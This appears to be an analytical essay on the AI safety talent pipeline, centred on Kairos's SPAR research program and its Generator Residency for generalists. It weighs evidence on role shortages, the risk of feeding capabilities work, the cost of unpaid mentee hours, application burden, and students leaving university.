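In April 2026, SPAR's organizers at Kairos argued that the field had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. Generalists, in their sense, run programs, manage staff, recruit, make grants or start organizations. Kairos and Constellation, which provides offices for AI safety researchers, announced a three-month program for 15 to 30 generalists, called the Generator Residency.

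They estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programs for other kinds of work would train about 300. SPAR's two rounds could account for about 900 of the research fellows. Since SPAR mentees work part-time, the gap in training hours is smaller than the gap in the number of people trained.

The ratio of roughly eight research fellows to one other fellow does not by itself show a shortage of people for other roles, because the organizers estimated about the same ratio in the field's workforce, with a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. Their evidence from hiring is better. They said that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the basic requirements. They based this on their own experience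 and conversations with about 30 senior people, whose organizations they did not name.

The organizers also expected the shortage to get worse, for three reasons. Funding was likely to grow, and someone would have to turn it into working projects. Additional researchers outside the top 10 percent seemed to be adding less than before. And AI might automate research sooner than most other work in the field.

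A graduate of a selective program for people not yet at university made a similar case in 2025, after six months of unsuccessful fellowship applications. The writer argued that the field loses people whose main talent is for government or advocacy by testing them on research first. Someone who narrowly fails that test might be exceptional at another job but never learn that it exists. Research fellowships also give their alumni an advantage in hiring for management jobs, because employers take a fellowship as proof of commitment, while an experienced manager from a technology company has no equally familiar way to show it.

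An employer replied in the comments that they would still choose the researcher for such a job. They had trained technical people to manage adequately, but could not teach a career manager enough of the technical side to set priorities. If that is typical, SPAR may also help supply managers, but only those who can first get into a research program.

Readers of the April post disagreed about how much AI safety knowledge the other jobs require. One reader who managed operations at a think tank thought a really good program manager could learn a new field in two or three weeks. A co-author replied that managers in small organizations make strategic decisions almost every week, and that newcomers can take months to understand the field's priorities. Another reader, with more than 12 years' experience building organizations, said employers kept rejecting them for having no background in AI safety.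 The Generator Residency received about 1,500 applications, so many people want this kind of work, even if few already meet employers' requirements.

*AI safety is maturing*, a small study based mainly on interviews with AI safety organizations, found that the shortage was uneven. One leader of a small research organization had recently filled an operations job through a referral and did not consider hiring a major problem. Others said they could easily find motivated juniors but lacked senior people with years of experience outside the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports the same pattern among researchers. The bigger problem may therefore be a lack of experience in both operations and research, which neither SPAR nor a three-month residency can supply quickly.

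Kairos is still expanding SPAR. The April post said it was not ranking generalists above researchers in value, and that the supply of strong researchers was "far from solved." If the best 10 percent of researchers matter most, a large program that costs little per person is a sensible way to look for them. Kairos also believes that people early in their careers now start doing useful work much sooner than it once expected. Its new grant lets it expand SPAR without cutting its programs for generalists.

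*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds projects to bring people into the field, argues that someone who persuades several capable people to work on AI risk can achieve more than they would alone. According to *80,000 Hours' AI safety fieldbuilding*, more than 60 percent of several hundred people in the field told Coefficient Giving that a particular project of this kind was among the most important influences on their path. The survey left out people who took part in such projects and went into other fields, and it covered much more than student research.

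One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* would already give beginners less priority, because AI may be doing the research by the time they are ready. Another reader replied that people in AI safety have most of their impact outside their own research, and that newcomers can use AI to make up for missing experience. If that reply is right, SPAR should care less about how many papers a team finishes than about whether mentees learn to judge which work is worth doing.

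The April post, however, gives a reason to be cautious about expanding. It describes research fellowships as better at turning people open to different careers into researchers than at helping researchers consider other jobs. A larger SPAR could therefore draw away some of the generalists Kairos is looking for. Kairos could reduce this risk by offering more SPAR projects in which mentees organize a conference or design a training program, alongside projects that end in a paper.

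### Could SPAR speed up AI development?

Students who learn machine learning research for a safety project can later use it in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. One person defended MATS against this worry with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the participants went into capabilities work.

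The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio may be the wrong measure. The program has also enlarged the capabilities workforce by 5 percent. If safety researchers mainly need more time before very powerful systems arrive, faster capabilities progress could do more harm than the additional safety researchers can offset.

The example probably exaggerates the damage. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that MATS reports 80 percent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If so, at most a fifth could have gone only into capabilities work, and some of those would have done so without MATS. The share could be higher for a short remote program such as SPAR. But many SPAR mentees can already do machine learning when they apply, so a three-month project adds less to their chances of getting a capabilities job than it would to a beginner's.

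When Kairos searches for former participants, it could learn more by counting capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs, and by doing the same for applicants whom mentors narrowly rejected.

Making students study AI safety before they do research, as Oxford's group did, gives them a reason to care about the risks, but it is a weak test of their motives. A course like MIT's takes about 16 hours, and an ambitious student might sit through it just to get a research project. A strict requirement can also keep out students who aren't yet committed to the field. They are the most likely to leave it afterward, but they are also the ones whose plans a program can change the most.

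Requiring the course alongside the project, as the Berkeley group did in 2023, seems a better compromise for newcomers. SPAR could do this online, although it would add to mentees' unpaid hours.

### What does it cost the students?

A SPAR mentee works 65 to 260 hours in a round without pay. For a student who could otherwise earn $20 an hour, that means giving up $1,300 to $5,200. Some mentees take on several projects. An earlier version of the rules said SPAR would contact anyone whose commitments exceeded 30 hours a week, which is close to a full-time job on top of a degree, to check that they could keep it up.

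Students who need a paid job are therefore less able to take part, however good they are. MATS offers its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, but unpaid experience helps applicants get in. Paying 500 SPAR mentees $20 an hour for ten hours a week would cost $1.3 million a round. If Kairos spent the $50 million evenly, two rounds a year would use about a tenth of its annual budget. It could spend much less by paying only those who need the money.

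A stipend would probably attract even more applicants, and applications have already risen much faster than places. If the autumn 2026 round had about 5,400 unsuccessful applicants and each spent three hours applying, they spent 16,200 hours. 130 mentors supervising for ten hours a week each would take about twelve and a half weeks to work that many hours. Kairos hopes eventually to build a shared application system for research programs, so that applicants don't have to answer similar questions repeatedly.

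Rejection can also drive away people the field wants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and warns that hurried reviewers may turn down promising people for fairly random reasons. It suggests listing similar programs in rejection emails, telling applicants when they met the standard but there was no room, and letting those who came close go straight to the interview stage at another program. Kairos has tried to word its decisions so that promising applicants don't give up and people who might do better in another career consider one.

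Leaving university is a much larger risk than wasting a few hours on an application. Kairos describes dropping out to work on AI safety as one of several "highly risky lateral moves" people are now making. A student may be right to leave for a good job with an experienced manager, especially if they expect the next few years to matter most. But someone who leaves after one successful project, with no job arranged, is relying on very noisy evidence of their ability.

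The job market could also become harder for them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicts that employers will need fewer juniors as AI improves, and notes that some government jobs require a particular degree. A reader of *AI safety is maturing* added that a career in the field is a gamble because donations fund much of it. Many universities let students take a semester or a year off, so they can often try the work and still go back. Program staff who encourage students to move quickly should tell them to ask about taking leave before they withdraw.
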